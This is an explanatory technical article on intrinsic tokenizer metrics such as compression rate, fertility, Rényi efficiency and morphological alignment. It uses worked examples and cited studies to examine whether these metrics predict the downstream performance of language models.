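# Intrinsic proxy metrics for language-model components: whether tokenizer compression and similar measures predict downstream performance

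## What a tokenizer does and why it is judged by cheap measurements

An intrinsic metric is a number that a developer can compute from one component of a language model and some data, without training a model. Developers use these metrics as proxies for the quality of the full model, which takes more compute to measure. The best-studied case is the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a language model reads and writes. Developers have long judged tokenizers by how few units they produce from a text, but researchers still disagree about whether this is sound.

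A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every unit that could come next. Training means running the network over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probabilities of the units that did come next. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely units, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

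A tokenizer splits text into units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a comma or a single letter, but it must come from a fixed list, the tokenizer's vocabulary. The list is necessary because a neural network computes with numbers, not letters. Each token has its own vector, a row of numbers in a lookup table, and the model works on the resulting sequence of vectors (Meister, 2026, *TokEval*).

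A tokenizer could split text into letters or whole words, but both have drawbacks. Letters need only a tiny vocabulary, but they turn every text into a very long sequence, which makes a model slower and more expensive to train and run. Words give short sequences, but no list of words is ever complete. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this problem in translation systems with vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A German compound such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant) may be too rare for any list, but anyone who knows its parts can translate it. So they kept frequent words whole and split rare ones into parts, and nearly all large language models now use some version of this method.

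### From text to tokens in three stages

*Tokenization Is More Than Compression* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) divides tokenization into three stages. The first, pre-tokenization, applies rules that set boundaries no token may cross. The usual rule starts a new chunk at every space and attaches the space to the chunk that follows, so " New" can be a token but "New York" cannot. Another common rule, which Meta's Llama models made popular, makes every digit a separate token.

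The next step is vocabulary construction, in which an algorithm goes through a body of text and builds a list of tokens within the boundaries the rules set. The developer chooses the size of the list.

The last stage is segmentation, which cuts a given text into tokens from the finished vocabulary. This is less automatic than it sounds, because one vocabulary usually allows many cuts. Schmidt and colleagues give four for the word "intractable":

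- int ract able
- in trac table
- in tractable
- int r act able

Suppose a vocabulary contains every piece in those four lines. A tokenizer that works from left to right and always takes the longest matching token will start with "int", which is longer than "in", and produce three tokens, "int ract able". With the same vocabulary, a tokenizer that minimizes the number of tokens will produce two, "in tractable".

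A model receives different inputs when the same text is split differently. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) shows five ways to split the phrase "Hello World" using a single vocabulary, and gives each token's position in that vocabulary. If the first word is split into "Hell" and "o", the network receives 13586, 137 and 255. If it is split into "H" and "ello", the network receives 320, 7363 and 255. The numbers don't indicate that both sequences spell the same phrase, so the network has to learn this from training, if it learns it at all.

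### Two ways to build a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers come from one of two algorithms. The more common is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 to compress data, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token.

Their paper includes a toy text of "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (The counts here leave out the end-of-word marker that they add to each word.) Split into single letters, the text has 79 tokens and a vocabulary of ten. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair "s" and "t" also occurs nine times, so BPE needs a rule for ties. Here it picks the pair that comes first in the text.

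| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | Tokens in the text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 79 |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | 70 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | 61 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | 54 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | 47 |

At the start, "w" was followed by "e" eight times, more often than "l" was followed by "o", yet "w" and "e" are never merged. Six of those eight occurrences were in "newest", where the first merge made the "e" part of "es". Early merges change which pairs remain for later merges and how often they occur.

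To segment new text, BPE applies the merges in the same order. The word "lowest" does not appear in the toy text, but the four merges split it into "low" and "est", roughly as a linguist would. This is partly luck, since the algorithm only counts pairs and has no information about word endings. In practice, training runs for tens of thousands of merges, and the tokenizers Meister trained for *TokEval* have about 128,000 entries each.

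The last column of the table falls each time by exactly the number in the column before it. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, prove that this always holds if we count only non-overlapping occurrences. Choosing the most frequent pair therefore means choosing the merge that shortens the text most. So BPE is a greedy procedure for lowering the corpus token count, the total number of tokens a tokenizer produces from a fixed body of text. It takes the best single merge at each step, so it may miss a better list of merges. Finding the best list is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large texts.

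Kudo's algorithm, UnigramLM, instead starts with a vocabulary far larger than the developer wants, for instance all the characters and the most frequent strings in the text, and shrinks it. It estimates a probability for each token and, assuming that tokens occur independently, multiplies these to get the probability of a segmentation. Suppose "in" has probability 0.01 and "tractable" 0.00002, while "int", "ract" and "able" have 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.005. Then "in tractable" is 400 times as probable as "int ract able", so UnigramLM prefers it. To shrink the vocabulary, the algorithm calculates how much less probable the whole text would be without each token. It drops the tokens whose removal would reduce that probability least (a fifth of them at a time, in Kudo's example), re-estimates the probabilities and repeats. It always keeps single characters so that the tokenizer can still spell out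 words that weren't in the text.

Yavuz and colleagues point out that BPE and UnigramLM differ in both their objective and how they build a vocabulary. BPE adds tokens to a small vocabulary to encode the text in fewer tokens, while UnigramLM removes tokens from a large vocabulary to keep the probability of the text high. So if a model with a BPE tokenizer outperforms one with a UnigramLM tokenizer, we can't conclude from that result alone that having fewer tokens was the reason.

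### Seconds against weeks

Meister separates two kinds of evaluation. An intrinsic metric requires only the tokenizer and some text. Examples are the corpus token count and the compression rate, which is the length of a text divided by its number of tokens. An extrinsic metric measures how well a language model trained with the tokenizer predicts unseen text or performs tasks such as answering questions and writing code. These results are usually called downstream performance because the model comes after the tokenizer.

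Meister says an intrinsic metric often takes seconds to compute, while training a model to see the tokenizer's effect can take days or weeks. In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues needed about seven days to train each of their networks. Meister's models have 1.27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and each trained on about 9.2 billion tokens using four Nvidia GH200 processors. *TokEval* compares 46 tokenizers, which requires at least 46 such runs, plus more to measure how much a score changes when the same model is retrained from a different random start. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) used 123 models to compare 54 tokenizers. Developers have to choose a tokenizer early in building each new model, and few could train that many models first.

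The choice of tokenizer matters because even reasonable tokenizers don't all give equally good models. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested 14 models that other researchers had trained with the same design and training budget but different tokenizers. Within a language, the gap between the best and worst average scores was 4.5 percentage points, taken over five languages. Model size may explain some of that gap, since a larger vocabulary needs a larger table of vectors, and this alone made the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, because three models with vocabularies of around 256,000 tokens ranked far apart.

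Commercial developers face the same choice, and at least one leading company has recently gone against the habit of preferring fewer tokens. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer that can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. Anthropic kept the price per token unchanged, so the same text could cost a customer more, and said that the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Fable 5.2 uses the same tokenizer and counts roughly 30 percent more tokens than models from before Opus 4.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because Opus 4.7 differed from its predecessor in many other ways and nobody outside the company can say what the tokenizer contributed.

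### What a correlation tells a developer

To test whether a metric is a good proxy, researchers usually measure it on a set of tokenizers, train a model with each one, and compute the correlation between the metric and the models' downstream performance. Two kinds of correlation are common in this literature. Pearson correlation measures how close the points on a plot come to a straight line. It runs from −1, when all the points lie on a falling line, to 1, when they all lie on a rising line, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the values matters.

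Here are five invented tokenizers. The score is in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Tokenizer | Compression rate (bytes per token) | Bits per byte of the model | Rank by compression | Rank by bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.90 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.88 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4.5 | 0.89 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5.0 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |

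Both columns of ranks run from the lowest value to the highest. The differences between the ranks are −4, −2, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 38. With no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 38 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = −0.90. The Pearson correlation for the same data is −0.81. If A's model had done much worse and scored 2.00, Pearson would change to −0.72 because it is sensitive to outliers. Spearman would stay at −0.90 because A already had the worst score, so the ranks would not change.

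A negative correlation is the desired result here because it means that higher compression goes with lower bits per byte, and lower is better. If performance were measured by the share of test questions answered correctly, the desired correlation would be positive. The sign also depends on the tokenizer metric. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, rises as compression gets worse, so someone who believes in compression expects fertility to correlate positively with bits per byte. In *TokEval*, the strongest correlation with bits per byte in the languages the models had trained on is −0.80, for Rényi efficiency, which scores how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. The correlation for compression rate is −0.51, so higher scores on both metrics go with better performance.

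Even a metric that correlates strongly with performance can lead a developer to choose the worse of two tokenizers. In the invented data, compression ranks nine of the ten possible pairs correctly, but a developer deciding between C and D would choose D because it compresses more, and get the worse model. For this reason, Meister and colleagues also tested how well intrinsic metrics predict the better tokenizer in a pair. They fitted a statistical model to nine metrics at once and used it to predict which of two tokenizers would give the lower bits per byte, with at least one tokenizer in each pair left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 70 percent of the time when each metric was a single number per tokenizer, and about 91 percent of the time when they measured the metrics separately in each of 31 languages, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

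In the same month, October 2026, however, Lopardo and colleagues reported that across 159 models in nine languages, no intrinsic metric consistently predicted performance across tasks, languages and model families. The two results can both be true, because the first is about how well models from a single training recipe predict text, while the second is mostly about test scores, across three separate collections of models. A developer with two candidate tokenizers and no budget for training still has to judge whether the one that scores better on a metric will give the better model, and on what evidence.

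## Computing the metrics from tokenized text

A developer computes an intrinsic metric by running the tokenizer over a text and measuring the output. Length metrics use the number of tokens, evenness metrics use how often each token occurs, and structural metrics use where the tokenizer split the text. Researchers sometimes use the same name for different formulas, and the choice of text or unit can change which of two tokenizers scores better.

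### Length

The corpus token count is the simplest metric. Yavuz and colleagues measured it on 47,384 English documents kept out of training. Their BPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 8,000 produced 59,559,835 tokens, and the one with about 128,000 produced 46,859,565. The second count is 21 percent lower only because the vocabulary is larger, so token counts should be compared only between tokenizers with vocabularies of similar size. A count also can't be interpreted without knowing what text it came from, since twice as much text gives about twice as many tokens.

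The compression rates of these two tokenizers are 3.84 and 4.89 bytes per token. Since the rate is the text's length in bytes divided by the token count, the two metrics always rank tokenizers the same way on a fixed text.

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is roughly the inverse of the compression rate. It is easy to interpret, because 1.0 means one token per word, but it needs a rule for what counts as a word. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces will treat a whole clause as one word. This may explain the large spread in Meister's results on web documents in 31 languages, where one BPE tokenizer averaged 4.4 tokens per word with a standard deviation of 11.3 between documents.

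Papers also use the same name for different metrics. Lopardo and colleagues use "fertility" for tokens per byte and "compression ratio" for lines per token. By their definition, a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token has a fertility of 0.25. Fertility defined as tokens per word could be that low only if tokens can span several words.

Length metrics ignore where the cuts fall. The splits "int ract able" and "in trac table" both have three tokens, but only the first keeps the ending "able" in one piece. A tokenizer can also improve its score by losing text. Three of Meister's English-only tokenizers had no entry for 32 of the 256 byte values, because those values never occurred in the sample used to build the tokenizers. They silently deleted any of these bytes that appeared in a text, such as an opening curly bracket. One of the three averaged 2.4458 bytes per token on web text, very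 slightly better than a repaired version, which averaged 2.4455. A developer can catch this by turning the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original.

### Evenness of use

Unigram entropy measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's frequency in the tokenized text and the sum is over the vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens with frequencies 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If all four tokens were equally common, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens.

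The number is also the shortest possible average code length, in binary digits, when each token is encoded separately. Giving the most common token the code 0 and the others 10, 110 and 111 achieves this average of 1.75 digits.

Entropy is not independent of length. Suppose a token occurs n times in a text of N tokens, so that p = n/N. Now take a very simple language model that ignores context and always gives each token its frequency as its probability. Its negative log-likelihood, the total number of bits it needs for the text, is −Σ n log₂ p. Dividing by N turns each n into p, so the result is the entropy:

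unigram entropy = negative log-likelihood ÷ corpus token count

For the smaller BPE tokenizer, Yavuz and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 625.9 million bits. Dividing this by 59,559,835 tokens gives 10.51 bits per token. The table compares this tokenizer with two others of the same vocabulary size. Yavuz and colleagues designed TopDownComp for the study. It prunes a large vocabulary, as UnigramLM does, but with the aim of keeping the token count low.

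| Tokenizer | Tokens | Negative log-likelihood (million bits) | Unigram entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 59,559,835 | 625.9 | 10.51 |
| TopDownComp | 59,304,113 | 625.9 | 10.55 |
| UnigramLM | 68,444,350 | 622.1 | 9.09 |

TopDownComp has a higher entropy than BPE only because it divides the same number of bits among fewer tokens. UnigramLM uses the fewest total bits, which is what its training minimizes, but it has by far the lowest entropy because it produces 15 percent more tokens than BPE. So entropy can rise because the token sequence is shorter, which most developers want, or because the total bits increase, which they want to avoid.

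Another problem is that the maximum entropy rises with vocabulary size. In *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel*, Zouhar, Meister and colleagues (2023) give an example with six tokens of nearly equal frequency and an entropy of 2.50 bits. Adding six very rare tokens raises the entropy to 3.08 bits, although the tokenizer now uses its vocabulary less evenly. They correct for this by dividing the entropy by its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. This ratio, called efficiency, falls from 0.97 to 0.86 in the example.

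They also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order, α:

Rényi entropy = log₂(Σ p^α) ÷ (1 − α)

Rényi efficiency = Rényi entropy ÷ log₂(vocabulary size)

For the four tokens and order 2, the sum of the squared frequencies is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.015625 + 0.015625 = 0.34375. Its base-2 logarithm is −1.54, and dividing it by 1 − 2 gives an entropy of 1.54 bits. The maximum is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the efficiency is 1.54 / 2 = 0.77.

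A higher order gives more weight to the most frequent tokens. At order 1, where the formula's limit is ordinary entropy, the same tokens score 0.875. They score 0.73 at order 2.5, and as the order grows without limit, the score approaches 0.50 and depends only on the most frequent token. Zouhar and colleagues chose 2.5 because it gave the best fit on half of their translation results, while Meister reports order 2, so their scores are not directly comparable. Unused vocabulary entries also lower the efficiency. If the vocabulary had eight entries and the text never used four of them, the efficiency at order 2 would fall from 0.77 to 0.51.

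Rényi efficiency can reward cutting words into smaller pieces. Zouhar and colleagues' software guide splits the words "picked pickled pickles" in two ways:

- pick ed, pick l ed, pick les
- pick e d, pick l e d, pick l e s

The first has seven tokens and the second has eleven, but the second scores higher at order 2, 0.93 against 0.85. The guide lists 0.91 and 0.80 under order 2.5, but the formula gives those values at order 3, so checking any software on a small example is worthwhile. Developers can also raise the score on purpose, for instance by adding duplicates of a frequent token so that its occurrences are split among them.

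Average token rank is a simpler measure of evenness. It is the average frequency rank of the tokens in the text, where the most frequent token has rank 1. The four tokens give 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.125 = 1.875, compared with 2.5 if they were equally common. A low value means that a few common tokens make up most of the text. But the average has no fixed maximum, and rare tokens can dominate it because one occurrence of the token ranked 100,000th adds as much to the total as 100,000 occurrences of the token ranked first.

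Other metrics compare the frequencies with Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency in natural language is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common word is half as common as the first, and the third is a third as common. Plotting the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank then gives a straight line with a slope of −1. Lopardo and colleagues fit a line to the tokens and report its slope and the average distance of the points from it. For the four tokens, the slope is −1.08 and the average distance is 0.10 in natural logarithms. Only the third token is far from Zipf's law, which would give it a frequency of 0.167 if the first token's frequency were 0.5.

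Neither the slope nor the average distance from the fitted line is enough alone. If all tokens were equally common, the points would lie exactly on a horizontal line, so the average distance would be 0, but the slope would also be 0 instead of −1. The result also depends on how many tokens are included in the fit. Lopardo and colleagues use only tokens whose log rank is at most 6, which is about the 400 most frequent if the logarithm is natural. Yavuz and colleagues mention no such limit. They report the absolute value of the slope, which for BPE rises from 1.03 to 1.48 as the vocabulary grows from 8,000 to 128,000.

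All these evenness metrics use only the count of each distinct token. Shuffling the tokens of a text would not change any score, and neither would replacing each distinct token with its own meaningless string.

### Fit to structure

Structural metrics need both the tokenized text and a reference showing where words should be split. MorphScore compares a tokenizer's splits with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. It relies on words that people have already divided into morphemes, and its data cover 70 languages.

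The word "unbreakable" has the morphemes "un", "break" and "able", so it has two correct boundaries. A tokenizer that splits it into "un" and "breakable" makes one cut, which is correct. Its precision, the share of its cuts that are correct, is 1, and its recall, the share of correct boundaries it finds, is 0.5. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. A tokenizer that splits the word into its 11 letters makes ten cuts. It finds both boundaries, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33.

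As this example shows, a tokenizer can raise its recall just by making more cuts, so a MorphScore based on recall is easy to misread. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this puts the metric in conflict with compression. Precision is undefined for a word that the tokenizer leaves whole, because the word has no cuts, so the score also depends on how the software treats such words.

Digit-boundary F1 applies the same formula to numbers. Meister counts digits from the right and treats groups of three as correct because they match thousands and millions. In 1234567, the correct boundaries are after the 1 and the 4.

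| Cuts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 234 567 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 123 456 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have three tokens each, so every length metric has the same value for both. A tokenizer that takes groups of three from the left, as OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer does, produces the second row.

The order of the last two rows can reverse on whole texts. In Meister's results, most tokenizers that group digits from the left score about 0.64, while those that separate every digit score 0.48. Short numbers probably explain this. A number of up to three digits has no correct cuts, so by convention it scores 1 if the tokenizer leaves it whole and 0 otherwise. A text full of two-digit numbers therefore favors grouping digits, from either direction, over separating them. The metric also treats the digits after a decimal point as a separate number,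 so the "correct" groups are 1 234 in 0.1234 and 12 345 in 0.12345, although the first digit stands for tenths in both.

For code, the correct boundaries come from a parser, a program that represents the code's grammatical structure as a syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are the smallest units, such as names, operators and numbers. Syntax-tree alignment is the share of leaves that both start and end at a token boundary. The three leaves of the line `total+=3` are `total`, `+=` and `3`. If the tokenizer cuts the line into these pieces, the alignment is 1. If it produces `total`, `+` and `=3`, only the first leaf has a boundary at both ends, so the alignment is 1/3.

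Cutting the line into single characters would also give a perfect score of 1, because every leaf would still start and end at a boundary, so Meister also measures identifier fragmentation, the share of programmer-chosen names that take more than one token. High alignment can also reduce compression. A BPE tokenizer that always separates punctuation marks from words has an alignment of 1.000 and averages 3.96 bytes per token on web text. A tokenizer built from the same data with GPT-4o's pre-tokenization rules, which let a punctuation mark join the word after it, has an alignment of 0.545 and averages 4.28 bytes per token.

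Meister and Lopardo and colleagues also use several narrower metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary utilization | Share of vocabulary entries that occur at least once in the text |
| Bigram entropy | How varied the next token is, given the token before it (Meister), or how varied pairs of adjacent tokens are (Lopardo and colleagues) |
| Trigram entropy | How varied the next token is, given the two tokens before it |
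| Character split rate | Share of multi-byte characters whose bytes end up in more than one token |
| UTF-8 boundary crossing | Share of tokens that span more than one character and leave at least one incomplete |
| Operator isolation | Share of operators, such as + and ==, that share no token with a neighboring name or number |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality between languages in the number of tokens per unit of text, where 0 means equality |
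| U-statistic | Average of a score that is high when a token's characters usually occur together and many different characters can come before and after it |

### Choosing the unit, the average and the text

Text length can be measured in bytes, characters, words or lines. Counting bytes requires no rule for where a word ends, but it distorts comparisons between languages. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Thai needs 2.74 times as many bytes as English for the same content. Counting lines avoids this distortion in parallel texts, where each line has the same content in every language, but most texts have no line-by-line translation.

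The table below compares two invented tokenizers on one sentence that takes 100 bytes in English and 274 in Thai. The last two columns give the average of the English and Thai compression rates.

| Tokenizer | English tokens | Thai tokens | Bytes per token | Lines per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 4.8 | 33.3 |
| B | 25 | 45 | 5.0 | 31.1 |

Higher is better in both columns, so B does better when measured in bytes and A does better when measured in lines. A needs three times as many tokens for Thai as for English, but its bytes per token are nearly the same in the two languages, 4.6 and 5.0. The choice of unit also reverses the ranking by Gini coefficient. Using tokens per line, the coefficient is 0.25 for A and 0.14 for B, so B is fairer. A seems fairer using tokens per byte, with a coefficient of 0.02 against 0.10 for B.

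The unit changes the order of the compression rates only because the table averages ratios. If we instead divide total length by total token count, A has 374 bytes ÷ 80 tokens = 4.7 bytes per token, and B has 374 ÷ 70 = 5.3. B also has the higher rate in lines per token, with 2 ÷ 70 against 2 ÷ 80. No unit can change this order, because the total length in any unit is the same for both tokenizers.

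The two kinds of average can also differ greatly within one language. Suppose a tokenizer produces 1,200 tokens for a 1,000-word article and 40 tokens for a ten-word message full of links. The mean of the two ratios is 2.6 tokens per word, but the ratio of the sums is only 1.23. Meister uses a ratio of sums for compression rate, so that short texts don't count too much, and a mean of ratios for fertility. This may partly explain why the two metrics rank some tokenizers differently. One UnigramLM tokenizer has better fertility than a BPE tokenizer (4.27 tokens per word against 4.34) but worse compression (0.0192 lines per token against 0.0235). Either the unit or the averaging could be responsible.

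The choice of text affects even metrics without a unit of length. Meister measured the same tokenizers on translated sentences and on web documents. One used ordinary BPE with pre-tokenization rules modeled on Claude's, and another used parity-aware BPE, a variant designed to treat languages more equally. The ordinary tokenizer had higher Rényi efficiency than the parity-aware one on the translated sentences (0.560 against 0.540) but lower efficiency on the web documents (0.544 against 0.562).

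It makes sense to compute the metrics on text that resembles what the model will read. A BPE tokenizer that Meister built from English text alone produced 9.57 tokens per word on sentences in 31 languages, more than twice as many as one built from a multilingual mixture. That is a good reason to reject it for a multilingual model, but not for an English one. The sample must also be large enough. A text of 1,000 tokens can use at most 1,000 entries of a 128,000-token vocabulary, and its unigram entropy can't exceed log₂ 1,000 (about 10 bits), however evenly the tokenizer would use its vocabulary on a longer text.

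Meister computed 98 correlations between metrics and model performance twice, once with each set of texts, to see how much the choice of text affects conclusions about models. Only seven gained or lost statistical significance. Five of these involved metrics that depend on the unit of length, which had changed from lines to bytes along with the text. The largest reversal was in the Gini coefficient, whose correlation with bits per byte across 215 languages went from −0.58 to 0.38, although the second value was not significant.

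## Reasons to expect compression to help a model, and reasons to doubt it

We can be more confident that a correlation between a metric and model quality will hold for new models if we know why it arises. Researchers have given three main reasons to expect such a correlation. Fewer tokens make a text more probable before the model has learned anything, shorter sequences let a model cover more text with the same compute, and even use of the vocabulary gives the model enough examples of every token. All three face serious objections.

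### A head start on prediction

Goldman, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Tokenization*, treat compression as the simplest possible language model. This model ignores both context and frequency and gives every token the same probability, 1 divided by the vocabulary size. The number of bits it needs for a text is therefore

bits = number of tokens × log₂(vocabulary size)

If a model gives every token in a fixed vocabulary equal probability, encoding a text with fewer tokens takes fewer bits. A trained model could always predict equal probabilities, so this bit count sets a minimum standard for its predictions. Goldman and colleagues argue that lowering the count should also improve the trained model, and they report correlations consistent with this.

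Compression may not help a model, because a larger vocabulary makes each token less probable. When Yavuz and colleagues enlarged their BPE vocabulary from about 8,000 to 128,000 entries, the token count fell by 21 percent, but each token took 17 bits to encode instead of 13. The total rose from about 770 to 795 million bits, so the tokenizer that compressed more gave the model a worse starting point.

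Even at a fixed vocabulary size, a slightly better model can reverse the ranking of two tokenizers. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and a model that gives every token equal probability, a UnigramLM tokenizer needs about 890 million bits to encode the same text that BPE encodes in 770 million. If the model instead uses each token's frequency, UnigramLM needs slightly fewer bits than BPE.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) make a more general objection in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Tokenization loses no information, so in theory the gain from having fewer tokens and the loss from having harder predictions should cancel out. For example, if each letter in a random string of 100 is equally likely to be "a" or "b", encoding the string letter by letter takes 1 bit per letter, or 100 bits. If the tokens are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", there are only 50 tokens, but each takes 2 bits,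 so the total is the same. Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel (2024) likewise note in *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* that a sufficiently expressive model could represent the same probabilities over characters with any tokenizer, although a bad tokenizer does harm in practice.

Delétang and colleagues tested this on small models trained on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. They used each model to compress a longer Wikipedia text and measured the compressed size as a percentage of the original. A lower percentage means better prediction.

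| Tokenizer | 200,000 parameters | 6.4 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 22.9 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| BPE, 1,000 entries | 25.4 | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| BPE, 5,000 entries | 23.1 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| BPE, 20,000 entries | 19.3 | 16.4 | 9.0 |

The largest vocabulary helped the smallest model and hurt the other two. But *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (Lester et al., 2024) points out that this test was unfavorable to BPE. Every model read the text in pieces of 2,048 bytes, so the BPE models couldn't read longer passages, as they otherwise could, and they did less computation on each piece.

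The two effects might also fail to cancel because training doesn't always find the best predictions. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) trained transformers on strings of 0s and 1s in which each character differed from the one two places earlier 80 percent of the time. A perfect predictor needs 0.72 bits per character. Transformers without a tokenizer never learned the rule and needed a full bit per character. Transformers with a BPE vocabulary of ten tokens came close to the optimum, even with up to 70 times fewer parameters.

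The transformers with a tokenizer still made little use of context and mostly predicted tokens from their frequencies. This worked because the frequencies of multi-character tokens reflect the rule. Suppose we cut the string into blocks of four characters and make each of the 16 possible blocks a token. The first two characters of a block take 1 bit each to encode and the other two take 0.72 bits each, which averages 0.86 bits per character. With blocks of eight, the average falls to 0.79. If all blocks were equally likely, it would stay at 1 bit per character for any block length. So tokenization helps here because some tokens are much more common than others, which the equal-probability argument leaves out.

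### More text, but less computation on it

Shorter sequences help more directly by letting a model use more text. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a window of 8,000 tokens holds 32,000 bytes of text at four bytes per token and 40,000 at five. Training on a fixed number of tokens also covers more text when the tokens are longer, and more training text usually produces a better model.

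The drawback of compression is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it does less computation on a text when the text is split into fewer tokens. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) raises this concern and cites evidence from Goyal and colleagues that even empty "pause" tokens can help a model by giving it more computation.

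Dagan and colleagues also built a BPE tokenizer without pre-tokenization, so its tokens could span several words. It needed 31 percent fewer tokens for code than Llama's tokenizer. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it further on 500 billion tokens, once with each tokenizer. The version with longer tokens saw more code, but it solved only 18.0 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, while the version with Llama's tokenizer solved 20.5 percent. Spending less computation on each piece of code may not explain the lower score, because a third tokenizer, with GPT-4's pre-tokenization rules, used 19 percent fewer tokens than Llama's and also reached 20.5 percent. Tokens that cross word boundaries may be harder to learn.

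*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the net effect on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 988 models that read bytes and group them inside the network, so the average group length could be set between 1 and 12 bytes without changing a vocabulary. They compared models trained with equal compute, so a model with longer groups could use the compute it saved for more text or more parameters. Loss was lowest at about 4 bytes per group and rose with shorter or longer groups. The best length fell slowly as training compute increased, from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹.

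They found a similar pattern in 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. The table gives the best bits per byte at the smallest and largest budgets in this comparison.

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | 10¹⁹ operations | 2 × 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 1.268 | 0.903 |
| BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 1.082 | 0.847 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 1.064 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE, which allows tokens of several words | 6.16 | 1.068 | 0.858 |

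With the large budget, BPE did very slightly better with most of its vocabulary disabled. Limisiewicz and colleagues rely on a curve fitted to all the budgets rather than on that small gap, and the curve also shows the optimum falling. They hypothesize that shorter tokens help because the model does more computation on the same text.

If quality peaks at an intermediate level of compression, the correlation between the two would depend on which tokenizers a study includes. More compression would look beneficial in a study whose tokenizers all compress less than the optimum, and harmful in one whose tokenizers all compress more. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that popular tokenizers tend to compress English too much and Hindi and Vietnamese too little.

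### Even use of the vocabulary

Zouhar and colleagues start from token frequencies instead. A very rare token appears too few times in training for a model to learn how to use it. Very common tokens are often short strings with little meaning of their own. So a tokenizer should avoid both very rare and very common tokens.

A tokenizer can be described as sending text to the model through a noiseless channel. Its efficiency is then the share of the channel's capacity that it uses, which *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) calls capacity utilization.

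Shannon entropy is a poor measure of extreme code lengths because it is a plain average of all code lengths. A token that makes up one millionth of a text has a code of about 20 bits but adds only 0.00002 bits to the average. Rényi entropy corresponds to an average in which the weight of a code changes exponentially with its length. Orders below 1 emphasize the long codes of rare tokens, and orders above 1 emphasize the short codes of common tokens.

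Two invented tokenizers have nine tokens each. Tokenizer A has one token with a frequency of 1/2 and eight with a frequency of 1/16 each. Tokenizer B has three tokens with a frequency of 1/4 each, one with 1/8, one with 1/16 and four with 1/64 each.

| Efficiency | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi, order 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Shannon (order 1) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rényi, order 2.5 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Both have an entropy of exactly 2.5 bits, so Shannon efficiency can't separate them. Order 0.5 penalizes B for its four rare tokens, and order 2.5 penalizes A for its dominant token.

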